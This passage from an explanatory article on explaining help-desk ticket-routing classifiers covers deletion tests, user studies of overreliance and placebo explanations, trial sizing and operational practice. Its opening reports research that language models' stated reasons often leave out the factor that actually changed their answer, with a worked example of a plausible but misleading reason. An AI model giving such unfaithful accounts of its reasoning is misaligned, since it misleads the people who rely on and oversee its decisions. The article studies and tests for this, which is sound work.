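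These experiments deliberately select cases in which something irrelevant changed the answer, so they don't show that three-quarters of all stated reasons are false. On an ordinary ticket, the most important fact is often obvious, and the model may well name it. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, but that study used only one type of hint, which tested whether models would go along with a user's opinion.

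Stated reasons therefore often contain real information, but omissions are hard to notice. *Lie to Me* summarises other research which found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. Faithfulness also depends on the task. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so a company can't use these rates to estimate how its own system performs and has to test the model it uses on its own tickets.

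### Testing a reason on the invented ticket

Suppose the model assigns the invented ticket to Mobile and gives the reason "The customer reports an error on a mobile device", with "mobile" as the quotation. The maintainers remove one word at a time and run the model again:

| Removed word | Remaining text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | loan payment error on mobile screen | Mobile |
| mobile (cited) | loan payment error on screen | Mobile |
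| screen | loan payment error on mobile | Loans |
| loan | payment error on mobile screen | Mobile |
| payment | loan error on mobile screen | Mobile |
| error | loan payment on mobile screen | Mobile |

The ticket keeps its Mobile label when the cited word, "mobile", is removed. The label changes only when "screen" is removed, even if "mobile" remains, and the stated reason doesn't mention "screen". The reason is plausible, but it would lead the maintainers to investigate the wrong word.

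"Mobile" may still have made the model more certain, which a single label can't show. The maintainers can run each version of the ticket twenty times and compare how often the label is Mobile. They also need repeated runs because the model's answers can vary. If it chooses Mobile in 70% of runs, two runs on an unchanged ticket will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so one changed label after a deletion is very weak evidence that the deletion caused the change.

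As with deletion tests of computed contributions, a natural rewording is also a useful check. If "loan payment error on mobile display" also goes to Mobile, the model is probably responding to the idea of a display rather than the particular word.

When maintainers change details that the model's stated reasons don't cite, they should include details outside the ticket, such as the order of the team descriptions or the sample tickets in the prompt. If the ticket goes to Loans whenever Loans comes first in the list, an explanation that mentions only the ticket's words is incomplete.

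**Requiring verbatim quotations** catches a different fault, which is citing words the customer never wrote. An ordinary program can check whether the quoted words occur in the ticket, and it would reject the invented "payment failed in the app". The check takes so little compute that the company can run it on every ticket. But it would accept "mobile", which is in the ticket but did not decide the label.

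**Repeating the request** shows how stable the reasons are. Suppose twenty runs all choose Mobile, but twelve of the reasons cite "mobile", five cite "screen" and three cite "error". If removing "screen" reliably changes the label, fifteen reasons left out a word the label depended on. As with LIME, agreement between runs would not prove the reasons are right.

To measure the system as a whole, a company can copy the researchers' design. It takes 200 old tickets that the model correctly assigned to Loans and adds an irrelevant line to each, such as "Forwarded from the Mobile floor". Suppose 40 tickets now go to Mobile, and the reasons for 10 of them mention the line:

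mention rate = reasons that mention the line / labels that the line changed = 10 / 40 = 25%

Some of the 40 tickets may have switched by chance. Running the original tickets a second time shows how many switch without the added line. The maintainers also learn that an irrelevant line can misroute a fifth of these tickets, which they would want to fix whatever reasons the model gives.

### Letting a simple classifier decide

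The alternative is to let a linear classifier choose the team and use a language model only to word the result. A program can then check every sentence against the contributions. When the language model makes the decision, the company can test the model's stated reason for its behaviour only by running it again. Running five shortened versions of each ticket twenty times takes 100 runs per ticket, or 38,000 a day at IsBank's volume. Such testing is practical for disputed tickets and regular samples, but hardly for every assignment.

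A language model may still be worth using if it routes tickets much better than conventional methods. Yu and colleagues found that Triangle, a language-model system, got 54.7% of first assignments right on Microsoft's past incidents, while four conventional methods got only 3–14%. The gap was much smaller on 200 public bug reports, where Triangle was right 63.2% of the time and the best conventional method 54.8%.

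IsBank's short tickets and large archive suit a linear classifier, which already worked well there. Incidents with long logs, or new teams without past tickets, are better cases for a language model. The receiving team should then see the model's explanation labelled as its stated reason, next to the quotation it relies on. That explanation may help an engineer understand the incident even if the model assigned the ticket for a different reason.

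A company could also combine the two, using the linear classifier when one team scores clearly highest and the language model when the scores are close. This might improve accuracy, but the teams that receive the close cases would get the reasons that are hardest to check.

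## Testing whether explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can match the classifier's arithmetic and read well without helping the team that has to decide whether to keep a ticket. Testing whether it helps requires giving it to readers and recording what they do. IsBank's project team did part of this by asking support staff to rate the word lists it had built after the phone calls.

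### The survey at IsBank

The readers were the same 14 application support staff who had answered the survey about IssueTAG as a whole. Aktas and Yilmaz randomly picked ten tickets that each person had handled in the previous week, or five for the two people who had handled only five. IssueTAG had sent 13 of the resulting 130 tickets to the wrong team. Readers saw the ticket, the chosen team and the six words that LIME rated most influential, with their weights. They answered yes or no to whether the explanation helped them understand the assignment, then rated how trustworthy the assignment was.

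They found 123 of the 130 explanations helpful. Their ratings of the assignments were almost as favourable:

| Rating | Correct assignments | Wrong assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy or very trustworthy | 109 | 10 |
| Not sure | 8 | 2 |
| Untrustworthy or very untrustworthy | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **117** | **13** |

Readers trusted 93% of the correct assignments and 77% of the wrong ones. Aktas and Yilmaz believe that the misassigned tickets lacked information, and that the readers would have made the same or similar mistakes themselves. Some tickets surely do lack information, such as one where a clerk writes only "screen frozen".

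Explanations may also cause overreliance, which means accepting a wrong decision because it is presented convincingly. A list of six words from the ticket, each with a bar showing its weight, looks like evidence. An engineer at Mobile who sees "mobile" and "screen" at the top of the list could easily agree that the invented ticket belongs with Mobile, although it also contains the words "loan payment error".

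Memory may also have affected the readers' answers. They had handled these tickets within the past week, so many presumably knew where each one had ended up. A reader who knew that an assignment was wrong might still have called it trustworthy, meaning that they could see how the mistake had happened.

The survey can't show whether the explanations led readers to trust the errors, because every reader saw explanations. If another group had rated the same 13 tickets without the six words and trusted only four of them, the explanations would be the likely cause of the difference, whereas trusting ten again would suggest they had no effect. The sample is also very small. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 13 runs from roughly 50% to 92%, so in a much larger sample readers might have trusted half of the errors or nearly all of them.

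Aktas and Yilmaz also left the help-desk clerks out of the survey because the clerks neither used the assignments nor could change them. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a survey about the system, but the clerks were mostly non-technical and most needed plain language. It means nobody tested the explanations on the readers for whom "easy to understand" was a requirement.

### Catching the program's mistakes

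A proper comparison needs people who see the same outputs with and without explanations, and a task on which people can do better than the program alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies usually lacked such a task. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a program's help, but the program alone was right 87% of the time. Even a bad explanation would have raised their score if it made them agree with the program more often.

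Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and programs were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. One group saw the program's answer and its confidence. Others also saw reasons. For the reviews, these were highlighted words, much like those in a ticket explanation.

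On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, and the program alone was right 84% of the time. People did better than either when they saw the program's answer and confidence (89%), but adding highlights didn't improve their accuracy further (88%). Highlights made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The law questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the program was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious to people, who learned to be careful.

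People judged the reviews no more accurately when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand than when LIME picked them. Another version of the highlights also marked evidence for the opposite answer whenever the program was unsure. People then agreed with the program less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Smooth or pushy wording might explain why the narratives tested by Marusich and colleagues increased agreement with the program but not accuracy. Their study also compared different styles. Participants judged whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

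A neutral style was enough to increase agreement significantly. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, though Marusich and colleagues had not planned that part of the analysis. The extremely persuasive style had less effect, possibly because people found it unconvincing, and it also slowed them down. A help desk therefore can't assume that neutrally worded explanations are safe. However, the participants were members of the public judging students they didn't know, and a support engineer knows far more about the products than they knew about the students.

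People can also feel that they understand more without getting better at finding errors. In the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the bar charts that kept people closer to wrong scores also contained clues to the errors. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the grade on the CV was above average. People with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for people without them, but they were no more surprised by the wrong scores. Two-fifths of the participants had experience as recruiters, and accounting for this did not change the result.

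This makes the 123 helpful explanations at IsBank harder to interpret. Readers were asked whether an explanation helped them understand the assignment, and they could truthfully say yes without being any better at spotting a wrongly assigned ticket.

### Arguments for and against

If one-sided reasons encourage agreement, showing both sides might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with high-school graduates and problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The readers knew enough to follow an argument but not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. Their results imply these rates of acceptance:

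| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full working text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the working text | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and working texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures are less clear-cut than that. One-sided arguments and the full working text each raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by only five and two points respectively. Those smaller rises could easily be chance in groups of this size, and the six-point drop in the last row could be chance too.

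Still, the idea suits ticket routing, because the contrast between Mobile and Loans already gives arguments for and against. That contrast deserves testing before a list of reasons for Mobile alone. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, though, highlighting the evidence for both answers did no better overall than showing the model's confidence.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation may reassure people regardless of what it says. Researchers test this with placebic explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. If readers react to these as they do to real explanations, the content isn't causing the reaction.

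The best test with professionals built on an earlier one that had more encouraging results. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to review payments at an online retailer. The analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the payment details, 51% when they also saw a classifier's risk score, and 57–60% when they saw the score with an explanation. Explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the difference with and without explanations was not statistically significant.

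Some of the same researchers then repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out that half of the payments in the earlier sample were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the payments that analysts really reviewed. The analysts also could not refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. And counting correct answers treats missing a fraud and blocking a legitimate customer as equally costly, which no retailer would do.

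The new experiment corrected all three points and used 500 payments for each condition. It also added two kinds of placebo explanation. "Random" explanations listed inputs picked by chance, and "irrelevant" ones listed details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | Average time per decision | Decisions they felt sure about |
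|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 12% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 24% |
| Score with SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 27% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 33% |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 36% |
| Score with random explanation | 9.0% | 56 s | about as many as with the score alone |
| Score with irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 s | about as many as with the score alone |

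The score made the analysts faster. The real explanations, including those from TreeInterpreter (another method of computing contributions), slowed them down again and did not significantly improve their decisions. With these explanations, the analysts were more confident but did not refer fewer payments to a colleague. They noticed that something was wrong with the placebo explanations and rated the information in them much lower, yet their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

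Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had learned to ignore explanations, which would make real and placebo explanations look more alike than they are. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said explanations had pointed them to parts of the data worth checking, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted details compared with the company's past decisions.

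*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several other placebo studies, whose results conflict. In one, a program recommended healthy choices, and placebic explanations changed people's trust as much as real ones did. In another, people agreed with a classifier much more often when they were given placebic explanations than when they were given none. In a third, placebic explanations raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. The same researchers had earlier found that people learning to solve chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. According to Lukassen and colleagues, users rated the two kinds as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in test results.

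Lukassen and colleagues also ran a placebo test on narratives. Across five experiments, they collected 2,730 judgements about 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The judgements came from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. In the placebo experiment, the models estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right in 45% of cases without a narrative, 48% with the real one and 46% with a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence rose from 3.8 out of 5 without a narrative to about 3.9 with either one.

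None of the five experiments showed a significant gain in accuracy, and one showed a loss. The researchers also distorted the data on past consumption to make the forecasts unreliable, and had new narratives written about these forecasts. Readers recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they had no narrative and 15% when they had one. The narratives described the distorted inputs faithfully and made them sound sensible.

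This is only an indirect warning for ticket routing, because no people took part and the task was judging forecasts. The increase in confidence was small, and for the placebo it narrowly missed statistical significance. The results are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from narratives.

### A factory where explanations helped

Explanations clearly improved people's work at a Siemens factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), a whole shift of workers inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, as they did in their normal jobs. Each worker judged 200 pictures, for 9,600 judgements in total. All saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100. Half also saw a heatmap that coloured the spot where a program had detected a possible defect.

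The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faultless and defective products. Workers who saw only the score reached 88.6%, and those with heatmaps reached 96.3%. The heatmap group followed correct predictions more often and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4% for the score-only group. They took no longer, at about five seconds per picture, and nearly three-quarters of them did better than the program alone.

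The same design gave a more mixed result with 113 American radiologists who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because the radiologists accepted more of the program's correct predictions. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without, a decline that a company measuring only overall accuracy would have missed.

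The explanations probably helped at Siemens because the workers could check them. When a heatmap highlighted a solder joint, a worker could compare it with a picture of a faultless one and see whether it was damaged. A lesion on an X-ray is harder to confirm by looking again. Marusich and colleagues also cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations helped visitors to pick mushrooms.

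An engineer can easily see that a highlighted word such as "screen" is in a ticket, but still has to know the products to tell whether the fault is in the app. The explanation would be easier to check if it led to something the engineer could look up, such as a log that shows whether the loan system returned an error. Engineers who know their products well may be more like the factory workers, and new staff more like the exam readers. This is a guess, but a company that already runs a classifier can test it.

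### A trial with live tickets

The company can randomly choose, for each new ticket, whether the receiving team sees an explanation. Everything else stays the same, including the classifier. A ticket that moves to another team stays with or without its explanation, so that Mobile and Loans see the same screen when they discuss it. Such a trial isn't suitable for decisions where the law entitles people to reasons.

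It should record three things:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result that favours explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised misassignments | Share of wrongly assigned tickets that the first reader passes on within an hour of opening them | Higher |
| Rerouting time | Median time from a wrongly assigned ticket's arrival until it reaches the team that closes it | Shorter |
| Wrongful rejections | Share of correctly assigned tickets that the team passes on | No higher |

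The one-hour limit is arbitrary, but some limit is necessary because nearly every misassigned ticket eventually leaves the wrong team. Without a limit, the share of recognised errors would be close to 100% in both groups. Rerouting time matters separately because a team may see at once that a ticket isn't its own but not know where to send it. An explanation that mentions Loans could help the team reroute the ticket even if it doesn't help anyone spot the error.

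Wrongful rejections, when a team rejects a ticket that belongs to it, are the easiest outcome to overlook, and they can cancel out the benefit of explanations. On an average day, IssueTAG misassigned about 64 tickets and correctly assigned about 316. If explanations raised the share of recognised errors by 15 points, teams would catch about ten more errors a day. If the same explanations also made teams reject three more of every hundred correctly assigned tickets, that would add nine or ten wrongful rejections a day. A team lead who reads that "loan" counted against Mobile may well start to doubt tickets that do belong to Mobile.

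Which team closed a ticket usually shows whether the assignment was wrong. If several teams worked on the ticket in turn, someone who knows the products should judge whether the assignment was wrong, without knowing whether the first reader saw an explanation.

The comparison has to include every ticket in both groups, whether or not anyone opened the explanation. Readers probably open explanations mostly for tickets that already look odd, so if the company counted only those, it would be comparing odd tickets with ordinary ones.

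The trial can underestimate the effect of explanations because readers remember what they learn from them. A reader who learns from Monday's explanations that the classifier gives too much weight to the word "screen" can use that knowledge on Tuesday's unexplained tickets, which improves the results for the group without explanations. Giving explanations to only some readers would prevent this, unless the readers talk to each other, but it would make the estimate much less precise.

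The company shouldn't use placebos in a live trial, since a list of random words could waste a team's time. It can test them on old tickets instead, with readers who have not seen those tickets before. Help-desk clerks could also take part, by choosing a team for each ticket with and without an explanation. Making half of the old tickets misassignments would produce more errors from fewer readers, but the two fraud experiments are a reason to keep the real proportion, since people who expect more errors may judge differently.

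### How many misassignments the trial needs

The number depends on the size of the improvement that the company wants to be able to detect. Suppose that readers recognise 50% of misassignments without explanations, and that a rise to 65% would be worth having. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the approximate number of misassignments for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

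The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For 50% and 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or 166. A slightly more exact version gives 170, and smaller improvements take far more:

| Errors recognised without and with explanations | Misassignments per group | Working days at 64 errors a day |
|---|---|---|
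| 50% and 65% | about 170 | 5–6 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 | 12 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 | 49 |

The 50% is only an assumption. The company can measure the real figure during a week or two without explanations and then choose the size of the trial. Jesus and colleagues similarly used the results of their early stages to calculate that 300 payments per method would be enough to detect a 15-point difference.

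Five or six days would be enough only if every judgement were independent of the others, and they aren't. IsBank's 30 support staff would see about 11 of the 340 misassignments each, and a careful reader will tend to catch most of theirs while a hurried one misses them. If N is the total number of judgements, m the number per reader and r the correlation between judgements by the same reader, the judgements contain only as much information as this many independent ones:

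effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 340 judgements would count as about 167. This formula applies if the company gives explanations to 15 of the readers and none to the other 15. Waiting for more tickets would not make such a trial large enough. It needs an effective number of 340 judgements, but that number can never exceed the number of readers divided by the correlation, which here is 30 / 0.1 = 300.

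Randomising tickets avoids most of this loss. Every reader then appears in both groups, so a careful reader raises the share of recognised errors in both. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they randomised payments instead of people. Some dependence remains, because explanations may help some readers more than others. Similar tickets also tend to arrive together after a fault, and someone who has passed on one will recognise the next without an explanation. The analysis should therefore use a mixed-effects model, which can estimate a separate starting level and benefit from explanations for each reader. Lukassen and colleagues used one because their readers judged the same forecasts under several conditions.

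Three weeks would be a sensible length for the test at a company like IsBank. That is well over the five or six days, and it fits between two monthly retrainings, so the classifier wouldn't change partway through. It would also provide about 4,700 correctly assigned tickets. Without allowing for dependence between judgements, that is enough to detect a rise in wrongful rejections from 5% to 7%, or about six more tickets a day sent away from the right team at IsBank's volume.

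## Fitting explanations into daily work

Even if the three-week trial shows that teams with explanations forward misassigned tickets sooner, without rejecting more of the tickets that belong to them, the company still has to decide when to show an explanation and what readers can do if they disagree with the assignment.

### Always visible or on request

TRR adds a note with its predictions to every ticket at Ericsson, but the note doesn't explain them. Borg and colleagues report that the developers left explanations out deliberately, contrary to published advice for recommendation systems. The developers built a browser plugin that extracts the inputs behind a single prediction, and used it only when somebody disputed an assignment. One developer said the plugin had settled arguments with angry teams, because "more often than not" it turned up a plausible list of technical keywords.

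Extracting the reasons is easy because TRR is a linear classifier. It uses tf-idf values and fields such as the country, the submitting site and the severity of the fault. A plugin for such a system has to list these fields too, since one of them may have determined the assignment.

The developer's account calls for some caution. After seeing a list of keywords, a team may accept that the mistake was understandable and stop arguing, but still be left with a ticket it can't resolve.

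Two of the nine interviewees wanted no such detail, while the line manager at the low-level module thought reasons might be interesting when TRR's confidence was low. Asking people in advance is not a good way to find out whether they need explanations. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that people tend to accept an explanation when offered one, since accepting seems to have no downside. Counting clicks on a "Why did we get this?" link is more informative. In interviews for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Juneja, Lamba and colleagues, 2024), non-technical users of search engines did not always look for explanations and mostly wanted them for complex and critical tasks.

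Borg and colleagues suggest a "tell me more" button, and IsBank also let staff choose whether to see the reasons. Optional explanations suit a help desk where five out of six tickets reach the right team, but a reader who doesn't suspect an error won't click. A sensible compromise is to show one line of reasons when the top two teams have similar probabilities, and only a link otherwise. The invented ticket would get the line because the classifier gave Mobile a probability of only 55%.

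### What stands next to the explanation

TRR's note lists modules in order of confidence and stops once their combined confidence reaches 80%. If the first three modules have 50%, 20% and 12%, the note names all three. For the invented ticket, the note would list both Mobile (55%) and Loans (45%), so the Mobile team could forward the ticket to Loans if it isn't theirs. According to an interviewee from the low-level module, engineers at Ericsson used the list to send tickets directly to another module instead of back to the top layer.

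For the invented ticket, the engineer at Mobile might see this:

> **Mobile 55%, Loans 45%**
> "mobile" and "screen" pointed to Mobile. "loan" and "payment" pointed to Loans.
> Buttons: Send to Loans / Send to another team / Comment on this assignment
> Questions: Ayla, ticket routing, extension 214

Ericsson has a comment button like this one, which sends free text to TRR's developers. A comment button should be separate from the rerouting buttons so that an engineer in a hurry can pass on a ticket without first writing about the classifier.

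A rerouting button doesn't help if the other team refuses the ticket, so somebody must have the authority to end the dispute. At Ericsson, coordinators did this. One described module teams each insisting that another team should start, until the coordinators had to "put our foot down". A company that automates routine routing still needs people to settle these disputes.

Readers also want a person to ask. Participants in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) wanted to be able to contact an administrator or someone else responsible when an explanation left something out. Juneja and colleagues interviewed search users, who found Google's explanations too obvious but appreciated being able to contest results. Providing a name and telephone number takes little effort and may help an annoyed team more than a better list of words would.

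### Fewer errors to explain

The threshold that kept TRR from being cancelled also reduced the number of assignments anyone had to explain. Borg and colleagues give TRR's accuracy over all its predictions as about 50% in one place and 62.5% in another, so if TRR had routed every ticket, it would have sent between 38 and 50 in every hundred to the wrong module. With thresholds, it routed about 30 in every hundred, about eight of them incorrectly. People routed the rest and also made mistakes, but a team could ask them to explain their decisions.

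The project manager who championed TRR said that setting a separate threshold for each module gave the people in each module a greater sense of control. With these separate thresholds, TRR routed 25–30% of tickets by itself for one of the high-level modules and less than 20% for the low-level module, where errors had more serious consequences.

That control had limits. The low-level module's maintenance leader did not want automatic routing at all, but the developers feared that an exemption would set a bad example. The developers also later lowered thresholds to route more tickets. The maintenance leader proposed a compromise in which TRR would route a new ticket only if its confidence was very high, and otherwise try again after the morning meeting, when engineers from the modules had added their comments.

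If Mobile had a threshold of 60%, a person would have read the invented ticket first and probably sent it to Loans. IsBank has no such threshold, which saves the clerks' time on every ticket but means that its teams receive every doubtful assignment.

### Using the replies

Complaints are useful only if somebody checks them against the numbers. The word "problem", which drew a complaint at IsBank, probably had little influence, like "error" in the invented ticket. The maintainers could remove such a word without harm, but they should tell the person who complained that this won't change where any ticket goes.

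If the maintainers responded to a complaint about "screen" by removing that word as an input, the invented ticket would go to Loans, but a ticket that reads only "screen frozen" would lose its best evidence for Mobile. Before removing an input, the maintainers have to rerun old tickets without it and count how many assignments the change corrects and how many it makes wrong.

Often the word is not the real fault. Borg and colleagues describe several others:

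- Some tickets say little more than where to download the logs, which TRR doesn't read. The remedy is to add an input or ask for a better description.
- TRR could not distinguish radio products, radio software and radio hardware, and apparently sent everything to the software side. The categories or their training examples needed work.
- Ericsson sometimes added new units before anyone had mapped them to a module, so predictions went wrong until somebody updated the list.
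- TRR's training labels named the module that closed each ticket. Borg and colleagues suggest relabelling old tickets by the module that began the analysis.

Retraining alone won't resolve a single complaint. IssueTAG trains on the past twelve months of tickets, about 90,000, so correcting one label changes almost nothing. Someone has to check whether the complaint is part of a pattern.

It also matters when teams are asked for comments. In the IsBank survey, Aktas and Yilmaz asked for doubtful or missing words only when a reader had rated an assignment untrustworthy. That happened only with the "telegram" ticket, so the other 12 misassignments produced no comments. A short optional question when a team reroutes a ticket would draw comments on more of the errors, because by then the team has decided that the ticket belongs elsewhere.

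### Pushing work away

Anyone who knows which words drive an assignment can also use them to pass their work to another team. For example, the ticket "payment error on mobile screen" belongs to Mobile, which scores 1.7 against −0.4 for Loans. If someone adds "loan" once, the ticket still goes to Mobile, by 1.2 to 1.0, but adding it a second time sends the ticket to Loans, by 2.4 to 0.7.

Neither company reports such a case. It could happen wherever a team can edit a ticket and run the classifier on it again. The maintenance leader at Ericsson wanted TRR to take account of engineers' comments, partly out of respect for their work. Using the comments would probably improve the predictions, but it would also let a module's team word its comments so that the classifier assigns the ticket to someone else.

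Controlling what counts as evidence works better than hiding the explanations to stop teams from avoiding work, since experienced engineers will work out the influential words anyway. Maintainers can limit the classifier to the text that the clerk submitted, and accept a rejection as a correction only after another team has closed the ticket. They should also count the tickets that each team rejects and later gets back. A high count may mean that the team is avoiding work or that its responsibilities are unclear, so the maintainers should talk to the team before drawing conclusions.

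### Keeping a record of the decision

TRR writes its predictions, confidence levels and times into the ticket system. These records show what it did, but explaining why also requires the model that made the decision, and Ericsson replaces its model every week.

Suppose the Mobile team asks in April why it was assigned a ticket in March. The classifier has since learned from new cases, and the contribution of "screen" to Mobile's score has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. If the maintainers run the ticket through the April model, Loans wins by 1.0 to 0.8, and they would be explaining an assignment to Loans instead of the one Mobile asked about.

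The program should therefore save these items at the moment of decision:

- the text exactly as the classifier received it, because people edit tickets later
- the version of the model, including its table of word values
- the scores of the leading teams and the threshold in force
- the explanation that the reader could see, with the settings that produced it

It is easy to forget to record thresholds. Ericsson's thresholds changed over the years, but the changes were missing from the data, so Borg and colleagues had to allow for them when estimating how much time TRR saved. Storage is hardly an obstacle to keeping old model versions, since a year of monthly versions of IssueTAG's model would need about seven gigabytes.

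### Watching accuracy over time

A classifier gets worse as products and teams change. In tests at IsBank, a model trained on a single month of tickets from a year earlier was right 52% of the time, compared with 73% for one trained on the previous month's tickets and 82% for one trained on all twelve preceding months.

Individual explanations can't reveal such a decline. If Loans hands card payments to a new team, the classifier will keep sending those tickets to Loans because of the words "card" and "payment", and the explanation will look as reasonable as it did when the assignment was right. The teams may not notice either. A fall of five percentage points at IsBank would mean 19 more misassigned tickets a day, but spread over 62 teams, that is about one extra ticket per team every three days.

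IssueTAG's maintainers monitor its daily accuracy, which the program can calculate by comparing the team it chose for each ticket with the team that closed it. A method called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) searches these figures for days on which the average shifts. It applies a penalty for each shift it reports, so that ordinary ups and downs don't count. On the real data, PELT found three shifts: the reorganisation of 2017, the clerks' recovery from it, and the launch of IssueTAG. It found none after the launch, which Aktas and Yilmaz attribute to the monthly retraining.

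In 1,000 simulations of each type of decline, PELT detected a sudden five-point drop in accuracy after 2.7 days on average and a 20-point drop after 1.3 days. A gradual five-point drop over 100 days took 31 days to detect. The tests did not measure how often PELT raised false alarms. In the simulations, each day's accuracy was also available immediately. In practice, the program has to wait until a team closes each ticket, and misassigned tickets probably take longer to close, so the latest accuracy figures will look too good.

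Overall accuracy can also stay high when the classifier fails badly for one team. An average team at IsBank receives about six tickets a day. If all six were misclassified, the company's accuracy would fall by just over one percentage point, so the maintainers should check each team's weekly figures too.

### People who explain for the classifier

In many workplaces, people hear about an algorithm's decisions from a colleague. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* recommends such intermediaries and argues that passing on explanations can help expose bias. Field studies show that intermediaries add useful knowledge, but that their accounts can diverge from what the algorithm did.

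*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes a 31-month study of a Dutch police department. A program predicted where and when crimes would occur, and intelligence officers had to make its predictions useful to police managers. At first they copied the predictions into long lists, which the managers ignored. Then they tried to find out the reasons for the predictions. One officer explained that if a prediction rested on past burglaries, patrols might help, but if it rested on the area's wealth, the police should advise residents to improve their locks.

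The data scientists could list all the variables but could not identify the ones behind a particular prediction. So the officers searched police files and added likely reasons themselves, such as outdated locks. In the end they replaced the predictions with their own analyses, and the managers did not notice. The officers' advice may well have been better than the program's, but the managers credited it to the program and could no longer judge whether the program was worth keeping.

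Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 people in South Korea who drove for a shared-ride service that uses a program to change routes as new passengers book. Passengers blamed the drivers for detours, so the drivers apologised and offered explanations, such as that this was "the most efficient route overall", though they had little training in how the program chose routes. The study didn't compare their explanations with the program's actual reasons, so it can't show how often they were wrong. The system's logs didn't record these conversations, so the company couldn't use the logs to learn which decisions upset passengers.

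Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, conclude from interviews that bank staff who have to explain automated loan decisions need reasons and alternatives they can pass on to the customer. A go-between may also have its own interests. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025) describes Chinese agencies that use training and guidelines to shape how live-streamers understand the platforms' algorithms.

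At IsBank, the application support staff would be the natural go-betweens. They should pass on the stored reasons unchanged and make clear which views are their own: "The classifier relied on 'mobile' and 'screen'. I think the fault is in the loan system." They also need someone who is required to respond to them. When the Dutch officers suggested a better way to calculate the times of burglaries, the data scientists insisted that their own method was the only scientifically proven one.

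### One misassignment from complaint to correction

The table follows the invented ticket, "loan payment error on mobile screen", through all these arrangements. The figures are invented too.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Help-desk clerk | Submits the ticket. The program assigns it to Mobile and saves the text, model version, scores and explanation. |
| Engineer at Mobile | Sees that Loans came second, confirms in the logs that the app only displays the error, and sends the ticket to Loans. Comments: "'Screen' is only where the customer saw it." |
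| Support employee at Loans | Accepts the ticket, has the fault repaired and closes the ticket. Loans is now its correct label. |
| Ayla, the contact for routing | Tells the engineer which words decided the assignment. Finds 60 similar tickets from the past three months, 45 of which Loans had to close. |
| Maintainers | Test two changes on old tickets. Removing "screen" repairs 40 assignments but breaks 70. Adding pairs of neighbouring words repairs 38 and breaks three. They choose the pairs. |
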